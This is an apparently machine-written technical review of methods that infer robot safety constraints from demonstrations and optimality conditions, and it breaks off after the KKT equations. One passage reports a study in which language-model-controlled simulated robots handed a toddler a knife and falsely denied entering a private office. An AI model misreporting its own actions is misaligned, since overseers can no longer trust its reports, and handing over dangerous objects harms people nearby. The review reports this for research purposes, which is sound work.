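# Learning robot safety constraints from demonstrations, corrections and observed failures

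## What a robot safety constraint is and why it has to be learned

A safety constraint is a limit on a robot's states or actions that the robot must respect even when breaking it would help with its task. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, count collision avoidance, joint limits and safe contact forces among the old, well-understood limits, and control engineers already have good methods for all of them. Research on learned constraints deals with the limits that nobody wrote down. Researchers try to infer these from what people avoid when they do a task themselves, from how people push a robot to correct it, and from records of failures that damaged something or hurt someone.

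Until recently, few robots needed to learn safety constraints. About 5 million industrial robots are in use, most of them doing one repetitive job, according to Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) in *What “Safe Robot” Means*. Humanoid shipments are still small, with roughly 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind whom they quote, now expects robots in daily life within five to ten years, and says that three years ago the answer would have been "Probably not in my lifetime". Robot builders have long been optimistic about such dates, but the safety problem doesn't depend on the exact year.

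### The mug and the laptop

Suppose a household robot has to carry a full mug of coffee from the kitchen counter to the table, and the shortest route passes over an open laptop. Most people would go round, probably without noticing that they had decided anything. To describe what the robot should do, researchers use a small vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward:

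- The *state* is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next: the position and speed of the arm, how full the mug is, where the laptop lies.
- An *action* is a single command to the motors. The robot issues many of them each second.
- The *dynamics* are the way the state changes in response to actions, including how fast the robot can turn or stop.
- A *trajectory* is one whole run, the sequence of states and actions from counter to table.
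- A *policy* is the rule, nowadays often a neural network, that picks an action in each state.
- The *reward* is a number that scores progress on the task. Here the robot might lose one point for every second before the mug reaches the table.

Whether a motion is safe can depend on the dynamics of what the robot is carrying. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) cites a test in which a robot arm carrying water made an emergency stop. With a controller that ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. A controller that modelled the liquid took 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees. To avoid spilling, a robot therefore has to brake gently and start earlier when its mug is full, but it can brake harder when the mug is empty.

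The reward has no term for the laptop, so a policy that maximises reward will carry the coffee straight over the keyboard.

### The constrained decision problem

The standard repair is to add a second number. Alongside the reward *r*, each state and action gets a cost *c*, and the robot has to keep the expected total cost at or below a threshold ε. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem in essentially this form, leaving aside a term that rewards some randomness in the policy:

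$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \epsilon$$

Here π is the policy, *s* and *a* are the state and action at time *t*, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later events count slightly less. The expectation averages over all possible random outcomes.

The threshold ε determines whether the constraint is hard or soft. For example, a variant in the survey assigns one cost to the whole trajectory. If that cost is 1 when the mug ever passes over the laptop and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the fraction of runs in which the mug crosses the laptop. A hard constraint sets ε to the lowest cost that any trajectory can achieve, usually zero. With ε at zero, even one crossing in a thousand runs breaks the constraint, because no run can have a negative cost to offset it. A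 soft constraint sets ε higher. At 0.05, the mug may cross the laptop in one run out of twenty.

Because a soft constraint limits average harm, it allows a very harmful event if that event is rare enough. That may be acceptable for scuffed furniture, but a soft constraint is a poor way to write a rule about scalding a child.

A penalty, unlike a constraint, is subtracted from the task reward, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. Suppose the detour around the laptop takes six extra seconds and loses six points, and the designer sets a penalty of ten points for crossing. The robot takes the detour. If someone in a hurry then doubles the value of each second, the detour loses twelve points while the penalty stays at ten, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. A hard constraint would still prevent this, and the soft constraint would still limit it to one run in twenty.

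Constraints and penalties are closely related mathematically, though. Liu and colleagues explain that the constrained problem can be rewritten as an ordinary one in which the robot maximises *r* − λ*c*, and that with the right weight λ the best achievable value is the same. The right weight depends on the task's reward and dynamics, so someone has to work it out again whenever either changes. This is a good reason to learn the limit rather than the weight. A constraint and a well-chosen penalty can also produce nearly identical recorded behaviour, which makes them hard to tell apart from data.

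### What a safety filter does with the constraint

A learned constraint is useful only if something enforces it, often a safety filter. This program checks each action against the constraints before the robot carries it out, and changes or blocks unsafe ones. In the mug task, the policy proposes the next small movement towards the table. The filter uses a model of the dynamics to predict where the mug would go and whether the robot could still stop or steer clear afterwards. If it could, the filter sends the command to the motors. Otherwise, it substitutes a nearby command that keeps the mug clear, or switches to a backup manoeuvre such as a controlled stop.

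The filter can work without information about the task, so an engineer can swap in a new policy above it without rewriting the safety rules. But it enforces whatever boundary it has, even a wrong one. Tsai and colleagues describe 30 trials of CORE, a system that infers rules for a four-legged robot from camera images and enforces them. The remaining failures came from misreading the situation or drawing the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary. Thirty trials of one system is thin evidence, but it fits the more general criticism by Kim and colleagues that filters rely on a predefined set of unsafe states and a reasonably accurate model of the dynamics, and that a purely physical filter cannot detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in a given context.

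Some evidence suggests that a filter can work better with a better boundary. Tsai and colleagues report physical experiments in which a filter that accounted for the meaning of a scene restricted an arm differently when it held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge. In a kitchen, the same approach blocked the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave.

### Two ways to get the boundary wrong

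A missed hazard is something dangerous that the learned boundary leaves out. If the robot has no constraint covering the laptop, or has one that is too narrow, it can spill coffee into the keyboard. In a home, the consequences range from a repair bill to a burn, and some are irreversible.

The opposite error is a needless prohibition. The robot goes the long way round with an empty mug, or refuses to set a cup on the same table as a closed laptop. Each case is a small annoyance, but an owner who gets tired of them may well turn the protection off. Refusing is not automatically safe either. A robot that abandons the errand is still holding hot coffee, and Tsai and colleagues argue that it remains obliged to stabilise or set down the load after the task ends. An overcautious rule about laptops can also add danger if the detour takes the coffee past a toddler.

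Widening the margin around the laptop reduces missed hazards but adds needless prohibitions. Better evidence about where the danger lies can reduce both. Both error rates have to be very low because, as Rachman and colleagues point out, a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. A household might tolerate a hundred unnecessary detours a day for a while, but it could not tolerate even a few spills onto a person.

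### Why written rules run out

A person could write the rule by hand, as "do not carry mugs over laptops", but it would need exceptions and additions. An empty mug is fine, and perhaps so is one with a tight lid. The rule should also cover a bowl of soup, and it should protect a phone, a passport or a sleeping cat as well as a laptop. Each change adds a condition that the robot has to detect, and no one knows when the list is complete.

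Tsai and colleagues give several cases of this kind, mostly thought experiments. In one, a robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught round the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm never comes near the pitcher, so it obeys any rule about clearance, but the cord still pulls the pitcher over. In another, the robot has used a cloth on wet paint and only half rinsed it. Once folded, the cloth may look exactly like a clean one, so a rule based only on the current camera image cannot distinguish the two.

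Kim and colleagues argue that exhaustive specification and testing are infeasible in open-ended settings, because tasks and contexts combine into an effectively unbounded number of situations. Liu and colleagues add that some constraints are part of an expert's own experience and hard to state mathematically. Their example is the gap between cars merging on a highway, which drivers adjust for speed, congestion and weather.

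Written rules are still useful for limits that apply in any kitchen, such as a cap on force or joint speed, and nobody needs to infer these from data. Learning is needed for the many other constraints where the right limit depends on the situation, such as what is in the mug a robot is carrying and what is underneath it.

### Why a robot cannot simply ask a language model

Large AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, including a good deal about hot drinks, electronics and small children. They may have already learned the unwritten safety rules from this text, in which case a robot would only need to query a model.

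Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research programme at the company that makes Claude. They gave the five latest generally available Claude models six everyday scenarios, each in two forms. In one, the model answered a hypothetical in text. In the other, it controlled a simulated robot in the same situation.

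The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text. They did much worse when controlling the robot, often because they failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, even though it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the experiments to surface failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often a household robot would hand over a knife. The gap between the two forms of the same scenario matters more. A model can state the right rule in words and still fail to connect it with the robot's current state, and a safety constraint has to apply to states. The office result points to a different problem. If a model's report of its own actions is unreliable, the record of failures should come from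 sensors.

Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) reports similar evidence from real hardware. In the RoboHarm benchmark, three AI policies controlled two-armed robots and were repeatedly asked to do five deliberately hazardous tasks. In 300 trials the testers recorded 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model on one task. If they divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and the other 280 trials produced two refusals. The mug case is harder in one respect, because the danger is in the route and the instruction itself contains nothing to refuse.

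### What the evidence can show

The remaining option is to learn the limits from what people and robots do. In the kitchen, the evidence might begin with a *demonstration*, a recorded run of the task that researchers assume is safe, performed by a person or an expert controller. The person carries the mug round the laptop, although the straight line is quicker. A reward based on time doesn't explain the detour. A constraint on the space above the laptop would explain it, but so would a dislike of leaning across the table. Inverse constraint learning infers the constraints that a demonstrator obeyed from the demonstrations and the task reward. Liu and colleagues note that its methods usually take the reward as known, because otherwise many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same behaviour.

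A person makes a *correction* while the robot is acting, for example by pushing the arm aside as it heads for a laptop. This gives much more information about where and when the problem occurs than a demonstration does, because the person intervenes at a particular point on the robot's path. Corrections also cover mistakes that no demonstrator would think of making. But a push is brief and ambiguous. The person may have been protecting the laptop or their own elbow, or may just have wanted the mug put at the other end of the table.

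*Failures* are direct evidence that harm is possible. If the mug tips and coffee runs into the keyboard, nobody has to infer the danger from someone's behaviour, but it is still unclear which part of the run to forbid: the route, the speed, the tilt of the mug or the amount of coffee in it. Going round the laptop, driving more slowly or filling the mug halfway would each have prevented the damage, and a rule based on the wrong one may not hold in the next kitchen. Kim and colleagues also observe that real-world robot datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures, so robots have the fewest examples of the events they most need to avoid.

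## Inferring constraints from rewarding behaviour that demonstrators avoid

Demonstrations are much easier to collect than failures, but nothing goes wrong in them, so the robot has to infer constraints from the demonstrator's choices. When someone carrying coffee takes a slower route around a laptop, their choice suggests that some rule kept them from taking the faster one.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2020) illustrates the idea with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and, in the real world, a lion sits on the shorter one. The robot's training simulator has no lion, so a policy that maximises reward there takes the shorter bridge, and the robot is later eaten in the real world. An expert who knows about the lion takes the longer bridge. By comparing the two routes, the robot can infer that it should avoid the shorter bridge, even if it never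 learns why.

The comparison works only if the reward is known, and it cannot identify a constraint on behaviour that demonstrators had no reason to choose anyway. For example, people carrying coffee from the counter to the table have no reason to go through the bathroom, so the fact that they don't is no evidence of a rule against coffee in bathrooms.

### The maximum-entropy likelihood

To put a number on this evidence, researchers need a model of how people choose between routes. Most use the maximum-entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 for learning rewards. Scobee and Sastry (2019) adapted it to constraints in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The model assumes that people prefer trajectories with higher reward but choose among them with some randomness. The probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to the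 exponential of its reward, and is zero if the trajectory breaks the constraint:

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)}\,e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau),\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\beta R(\tau')}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau')$$

Here *C* is the set of forbidden state-action pairs, and *R*(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the trajectory avoids everything in *C* and 0 otherwise. *Z*(*C*) sums the exponential term over all permitted trajectories, so that the probabilities sum to 1. β describes how closely the person optimises. When β is zero, they choose among permitted trajectories at random, and when it is very large, they nearly always choose the best one.

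If a dataset *D* holds *N* independent demonstrations, its probability is the product of theirs:

$$P(D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^{N}}\prod_{\tau\in D}e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$$

Scobee and Sastry look for the constraint *C* that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. If *C* forbids any demonstrated trajectory, one of the indicators is zero, and so is the likelihood. Otherwise, because the demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, *C* affects the likelihood only through *Z*(*C*), and a smaller *Z*(*C*) gives a higher likelihood. Forbidding a trajectory removes its term from the sum *Z*(*C*), and the trajectories with the highest reward have the largest terms. Maximising the likelihood therefore means forbidding high-reward trajectories that no demonstration uses.

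Suppose a person under no constraint would run into *C* with probability *p*. Forbidding *C* multiplies *Z* by 1 − *p*, so each demonstration that avoids *C* becomes 1/(1 − *p*) times as likely. If people would otherwise have crossed a spot 90% of the time, forbidding it makes each demonstration that avoids it ten times as likely. If they would have crossed it 1% of the time, the likelihood rises by about 1%.

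### The mug example in numbers

A small version of the mug task has only two routes. The straight route over the laptop takes four seconds and the detour takes six. Each second loses one point, so the rewards are −4 and −6. In this example, β is 1.

With no constraint, the probability that a person takes the detour is

$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-4}+e^{-6}}\approx 0.119$$

Without a constraint, a run would go round the laptop with probability 0.119, or about one in eight, so the probability that three independent demonstrations all do so is 0.119 cubed, or 0.0017. If a constraint forbids the straight route, only the detour is left and that probability is 1. The constraint therefore makes the three demonstrations about 590 times as likely.

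That ratio is not yet the probability that the constraint exists, which also depends on how plausible the constraint was beforehand. Suppose that, before seeing any demonstration, the robot's designer gives it a probability of 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the probability afterwards is

$$\frac{0.05\times 1}{0.05\times 1+0.95\times 0.0017}\approx 0.97$$

After one demonstration it would have been 0.31, and after two, 0.79.

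These figures are sensitive to β, which reflects how much of a hurry the designer assumes people are in. For someone who barely cares about two seconds, β might be 0.1. Such a person takes the detour 45% of the time even with no constraint, so three detours are weaker evidence and raise the probability of a constraint only to about 0.37. Scobee and Sastry drop β from their equations by assuming that the reward is already on the right scale. The calculation also compares only two explanations, a ban on the straight route and no ban, although other constraints could fit the same detours equally well.

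A more serious problem is that the best-scoring answer is always to ban everything that nobody demonstrated. Suppose there is a third route, through the hallway, that has a cost of 10 and that nobody uses. Forbidding only the hallway raises the probability of a single detour from 0.1189 to 0.1192, forbidding only the straight route raises it to 0.982, and forbidding both raises it to 1. Banning something unused never lowers the likelihood, so a robot that chose constraints by likelihood alone could only repeat its demonstrations. Every practical algorithm needs some way to limit these bans, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do it.

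### Adding forbidden states one at a time

Scobee and Sastry build up the constraint from small pieces. Their algorithm takes a finite list of states and actions, the dynamics, the reward, the demonstrations and a stopping threshold. Each candidate constraint forbids one state, one action or one feature, a feature being some measured quantity such as the tilt of a cup. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

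1. Compute how a person would behave under the constraints found so far. At the start there are none.
2. For each candidate, calculate the share of runs that would touch it at least once.
3. Discard any candidate that a demonstration touches, and pick the remaining one with the largest share.
4. Check how much this candidate would improve the match between predicted and demonstrated runs. If the improvement is above the threshold, forbid the candidate and go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

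The method produces a readable list of forbidden items. Choosing greedily can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove a limit on how much worse the result can be. After two rounds, the chosen pair rules out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair. This guarantee falls towards 63% over many rounds.

They tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm overfitted the data and learned many false constraints.

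In a second test, sixteen volunteers walked round an obstacle on a floor that the researchers had divided into cells one foot across. The researchers first fitted the reward to recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle, which is a sensible way to get one. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, because those were enough to make the rest unlikely to be crossed, and it also marked three cells that were free. A lower threshold might have filled in the obstacle but wrongly marked more free cells.

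The main limitation is that the algorithm has to keep a table of every state. That is practical for 81 cells but not for a robot arm, because six joints with 20 positions each already make 64 million states, without counting speeds or the amount of coffee in the mug. The method also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. If one person carries an empty mug over the laptop, the algorithm removes the laptop from the list of candidates, unless the state records that the mug was empty.

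### A neural network in place of the list

Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network. It takes a state and an action and outputs a number ζ between 0 and 1, close to 1 if the action is allowed. The product of these numbers along a trajectory replaces the indicator in the likelihood. The network can handle continuous positions and speeds, and nobody has to write down the dynamics, because a simulator can supply sample runs.

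Training raises the likelihood by following its gradient, the direction of change in the network's parameters θ that increases it fastest:

$$\text{gradient}=\operatorname*{mean}_{\tau\in D}\,g(\tau)-\operatorname*{mean}_{\tau\sim\pi}\,g(\tau),\qquad g(\tau)=\nabla_\theta\log\zeta(\tau)$$

Here *g*(τ) is the parameter change that most quickly raises the logarithm of trajectory τ's score. The first term raises ζ along the demonstrated trajectories, and the second lowers it along trajectories from π, the policy that maximises reward under the current constraint. The two terms roughly cancel in places that both the policy and the demonstrators visit. The second term acts alone where the policy goes for reward and no demonstrator went, so the network marks those places as forbidden.

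To keep the learned constraint from forbidding too much, Anwar and colleagues add a sparsity term that subtracts δ·|1 − ζ(τ)| for each trajectory, demonstrated or generated. A ban therefore remains only if it explains enough of the demonstrators' behaviour to outweigh this penalty, which scales with the constant δ.

The procedure alternates between a forward and a backward step. In the forward step, constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise reward while keeping its expected cost, as estimated by the current constraint network, very low. In the backward step, the network trains on fresh runs from that policy and on the demonstrations. The forward step is the slower one, so Anwar and colleagues make up to ten updates to the network for each new policy. They reweight the old runs to correct for the change and stop early if the old policy's runs become too unreliable to use.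 The procedure produces a trained policy and, more usefully, a constraint network that they can apply to another robot.

Their experiments used simulated robots, including the "ant", a four-legged walker with 113 numbers in its state. The ant earned reward for distance in any direction, and walking backwards was easier, but the true constraint forbade it to go more than three units back. From 45 expert runs, the method learned to match the expert's reward and respect the limit. A baseline adapted from a standard imitation method did the same, so this result alone is weak evidence for the new approach.

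Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from the ant to a simple moving point with a different reward, and to an ant with two disabled legs. Only the agents using the constraint from their method performed as well as an expert. Agents using the baselines' constraints never broke the real limit, but they earned less reward than a policy that ignored it. The baselines' constraints forbade far too much, which became apparent only when the task changed.

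### Several tasks under one constraint

The sparsity term favours fewer bans in general but does not identify which bans are false. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses other tasks to identify them. Its example is a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. These tasks have different rewards but the same safety constraint.

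Demonstrations of several tasks help because the demonstrator goes to different places in each one. Someone carrying a mug from the counter to the table never goes near the sink, so a constraint learned from that task alone might forbid the sink. A demonstration of washing up rules out that constraint. If the person still goes round the laptop when carrying a plate, a bowl and a watering can, there is more evidence that the space above the laptop is forbidden.

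Kim, Swamy and colleagues set up the learning problem as a game. The "players" are two optimisation procedures with opposed objectives:

- The *policy player* trains one policy per task. Each policy maximises the reward of its own task while obeying the current constraint.
- The *constraint player* picks the constraint that penalises those policies as heavily as possible compared with the experts.

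If *J*(π, *c*) is the expected total cost of a policy π under a constraint *c*, the constraint player's choice is, apart from a scaling factor,

$$c_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_{c}\ \sum_{j}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_j^{k},c)-J(\pi_E^{k},c)\Big]-\Omega(c)$$

The sums run over all rounds *j* so far and all *K* tasks. The policy from round *j* on task *k* is π labelled with *j* and *k*, and the expert's policy is labelled *E*. The term Ω(*c*) keeps the constraint from changing too much between rounds. In the multi-task version, the constraint player may choose only constraints that the experts obey on every task. The procedure takes a reward and demonstrations for each task, along with a simulator and a class of possible constraints. It returns the constraint that does best on held-out data.

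For a single task, Kim, Swamy and colleagues prove that one of the constraints from the game leads to a policy that earns at least the expert's reward. This policy may violate the true constraint more than the expert does, but any excess shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The expert must be safe but need not be optimal. A similar guarantee holds on average for unseen tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, provided there were enough training tasks. Neither result implies that the learned constraint is the true one.

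### What the ant experiments found

Kim, Swamy and colleagues tested single-task learning on the ant with two constraints. One capped its speed at 0.75, and the other kept it on one side of a slanted line while the reward favoured running straight ahead. The experts were policies they had trained with the true constraint, and each supplied 20 trajectories. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds and ran everything on one consumer graphics card.

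After ten rounds, the learned line matched the true one to three decimal places and the learned speed limit was off by 0.006. Both policies earned more reward than their experts. The line policy was also safer than its expert, while the speed-limit policy was slightly less safe. For comparison, Kim, Swamy and colleagues adapted an earlier method by Glen Chou and colleagues, replacing its search over whole trajectories, which was infeasible for runs of 1,000 steps. The adapted method missed the true values by 0.311 and 0.246.

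These recoveries are impressive, but the method searched only a narrow class of constraints. Each constraint had to be linear and depend only on speed or only on position, so the method in effect had to find a single number in each experiment. When Kim, Swamy and colleagues added random noise to the experts' actions, the method no longer recovered the exact constraint, although its policies still got more reward than the experts and were as safe.

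The multi-task experiment was harder. The ant had to cross a maze to one of ten goals along the right-hand edge, and its simulated body could pass through walls with a penalty of one point per step. The learner didn't know where the walls were. For display, the researchers divided the maze into 100 cells and rounded the network's output for each cell to "wall" or "open".

With demonstrations for one goal, the network found all the real walls but added 15 false ones. Seven of these covered the goals of other tasks, which would have made those tasks impossible. Training ten networks separately and averaging their answers still gave 16 false wall cells, and taking the strictest answer in each cell gave 33. A single network trained on the data from all ten tasks classified every cell correctly. This suggests that the data must be pooled before the constraint is learned, because combining separately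 trained networks still leaves false walls.

The published settings imply about 4 million steps of simulated practice for the speed limit and 10 million for the slanted line. At 20 commands a second, a real arm would take almost six days to complete 10 million steps, and it would be breaking the constraint it was learning for much of that time. Adding tasks increases the number of steps, since every round has to train a policy for each task.

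### SafeQIL and the trade against reward

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) present a more recent method, which does not use an explicit constraint, in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. They object to Anwar and colleagues' practice of scoring a whole trajectory by multiplying each step's probability of being allowed. If a network gives each of 500 steps a 99% chance of being allowed, the whole trajectory scores below 1%. Training on such scores gives a policy little incentive to recover once it has strayed.

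Their method, SafeQIL, works on single steps. It learns a *Q-value* for each state and action, an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action. A second network, the discriminator, estimates how likely it is that a given state came from the demonstrations. The robot earns the ordinary task reward in familiar states. As states become less familiar, a penalty equal to the logarithm of the discriminator's estimate replaces that reward. The training also pushes Q-values in unfamiliar states below the value of the closest demonstrated state, so that a shortcut over the laptop doesn't score higher than the route people took. An action that leads back to familiar states still scores well.

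SafeQIL therefore learns a penalty rather than a safety constraint. It also produces a policy for one task, without a separate rule that a safety filter could enforce in another task.

Papadopoulos and Vouros compared it with other methods on four simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. A person steered the robot by keyboard to record 40 safe demonstrations of each task. The table gives average safety cost per run, with average reward in brackets. Lower cost and higher reward are better. VICRL, which is related to Anwar and colleagues' method, estimates a range of plausible constraints. SAC-GAIL imitates the demonstrations without learning a constraint.

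| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | No safety training | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past hazards | 34.2 (5.3) | 63.0 (21.9) | 44.8 (7.2) | 49.2 (27.5) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circle inside a boundary | 29.3 (27.1) | 5.5 (26.3) | 34.0 (11.9) | 392.2 (58.8) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press buttons with a car | 70.1 (−3.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 98.2 (0.1) | 299.3 (19.5) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push an object with a car | 57.2 (−0.6) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 88.0 (0.8) | 245.4 (1.5) | 0 (7.5) |

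On every task, SafeQIL cut the cost by between 30% and 92% compared with no safety training, and its average cost was lower than that of Anwar and colleagues' method. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, although Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently reduces violations compared with VICRL. The stronger argument for SafeQIL is that it lost less reward than VICRL on the button and pushing tasks, but its reward was still negative on both, so neither method could really do either task. Results also varied hugely between seeds, and on the button task SafeQIL's cost was 70 with a standard deviation of 73.

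The human demonstrator completed all four tasks with no violations, and no algorithm came close.

More data didn't help either. When Papadopoulos and Vouros collected two, four and eight times as many demonstrations for two of the tasks, nearly every method tended to get worse. They suspect that the demonstrator's habits drifted from day to day, producing conflicting examples for the same situation. They haven't tested that explanation, but it is plausible, and recordings from a household would be much messier than those from one person at a keyboard.

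### The distance to a household task

The constraints in these experiments nearly all concern the robot's position or speed. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) built a standard set of tests in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and in all five of its simulated robot-control tasks the constraint is a limit on one coordinate, which could not express a rule about coffee. They acknowledge that real tasks may need more complicated constraints and offer the benchmark as a stepping stone.

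The demonstrators also fit the inference's assumptions unusually well, because most are algorithms trained to maximise a known reward under a known constraint. A person demonstrating a task in a kitchen may take a longer route because they are looking for a spoon. If the robot's reward only accounts for time, that detour will be treated as evidence for a constraint that doesn't exist.

Cho, Jang and Park (2025) come closer to real manipulation with *ILCL*, which keeps the game between policy and constraint but searches for rules about order and timing, such as "stay in contact until the peg is in". They tested the method on simulated wiping and navigation, then on a real robot arm sliding a peg into a shallow hole. The learned rule still worked when they tilted the hole to an angle absent from the demonstrations. However, inserting a peg has a much clearer reward than tidying a kitchen, and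 the method still needs that reward to infer what the demonstrator gave up.

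## Inferring constraints from the mathematics of optimal motion

The methods in the previous section took millions of simulated steps to learn by trial what a robot would do without the missing constraint. Engineers can often calculate this instead. They know the link lengths and motor strengths of most robot arms, so a computer can work out which motions are possible and how much reward each would earn. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines, has long used such models to compute the best motion under given constraints. Glen Chou and several co-authors reverse the calculation, starting from a motion and working out which constraints would make it the best one.

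### Why every cheaper route must break a rule

Control engineers usually describe a task by a cost to minimise, which is the reward with its sign reversed. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, start from a safe demonstration that is also optimal, meaning that no permitted trajectory has a lower cost. Any lower-cost trajectory with the same start and goal that the dynamics and the motors allow must therefore break the unknown constraint in at least one place, because otherwise the demonstration would not be optimal.

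In the mug task, the demonstrator takes a six-second detour even though the straight route takes only four seconds, so the straight route must be unsafe at some point. The same is true of any five-second route that cuts the corner. The robot can infer this without a demonstration of someone carrying coffee over the laptop.

Here a single detour proves that a constraint exists, whereas in the maximum-entropy model it raised the probability of one only to 0.31. The extra certainty comes entirely from assuming that demonstrators always take the best permitted route.

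Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling to collect trajectories that score better than the demonstration on the task objective. The computer starts from the demonstration, changes it in a random direction by a random amount that keeps it possible and better-scoring, and repeats. A follow-up, *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019), showed that a simulator can replace the equations of motion. The computer samples motor commands, and the simulator computes the resulting trajectory.

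A trajectory with a lower objective value than the demonstration is weak evidence on its own, because we can't tell which part of it is unsafe. Varying only a short piece of the demonstration narrows down the possibilities. If the resulting trajectory has a lower objective value and differs from the demonstration at only one point, that point must be unsafe.

### Solving for the forbidden region

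The 2018 method divides the space into cells and gives each cell *z* a number *o*, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. The data then impose two kinds of condition:

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}}o_z=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper trajectory}}o_z\ge 1$$

The left condition permits every cell that a demonstration passes through, and the right one forbids at least one cell on each trajectory with a lower objective value than the demonstration. Finding zeros and ones that satisfy all the conditions is an integer program, a standard kind of problem with good solvers.

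There are usually many solutions. Suppose a more efficient route crosses two cells, A and B, that no demonstration has entered. Forbidding A, B or both would explain the detour, so neither cell is certain to be unsafe. If someone later carries a full mug safely through A, then B must be forbidden. Chou and colleagues count a cell as guaranteed unsafe if every solution forbids it. To test a cell, they add the condition that it is permitted and run the solver again. If no solution remains, the cell is guaranteed unsafe.

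They tested this on a 25-cell grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. A grid of that size has about 34 million possible forbidden sets. Four demonstrations alone reduced these to 256, and adding the lower-cost trajectories left 3. No further demonstration could have distinguished between the last three, because every lower-cost route through one of the two uncertain cells also crossed the other or a cell already known to be forbidden.

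The guarantee also extends only a limited depth into a forbidden region. To identify a single point as unsafe, the method requires the points just before and after it to be safe, so the robot must be able to enter and leave the region in single time steps. If the mug moves at most two centimetres per step, the method can guarantee only the outer two centimetres of the forbidden space above the laptop. A complete shell of that thickness would still keep the mug out, since the mug couldn't cross it in a single step. In practice the shell has gaps, especially along straight edges, where no shorter path enters the region at just one point.

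Like Scobee and Sastry's table of states, the grid gets too big in high dimensions. The 2019 method therefore assumes the unsafe region has a certain shape, such as a box with unknown sides, and treats a point as guaranteed unsafe if every box that fits the data contains it. This lets the method identify unsafe points in the region's interior, which the grid method cannot do. Chou and colleagues prove that the guarantees are correct if the assumed shape is right. The guarantees no longer hold if the true region needs more boxes than the method allows for, and it is impossible to tell from the data how many it needs, because the demonstrations may never have gone near some of them.

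In one test, a seven-joint arm brought a cup to a person. The unknown constraint limited the position of the robot's hand, to avoid crowding the person, and its tilt, to avoid spilling the drink. Given seven computer-generated optimal demonstrations, the method made no errors in what it marked as guaranteed safe or guaranteed unsafe.

### How a leftover pull reveals a boundary

Sampling lower-cost trajectories is hard for robots with complicated dynamics. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, avoid this sampling by using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a motion must satisfy if no small permitted change would improve it.

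The conditions work like a balance of forces. The task pulls the motion towards lower cost, and any constraint that the motion touches pushes back. At a best permitted motion the two cancel. If some pull were left over, the demonstrator could have shifted the motion slightly in that direction and done better. For a trajectory τ with task cost *F*, and constraints written so that *g* is at most zero wherever the motion is permitted, the conditions are

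$$\nabla F(\tau)+\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla g_i(\tau)=0,\qquad g_i(\tau)\le 0,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_i\,g_i(\tau)=0$$

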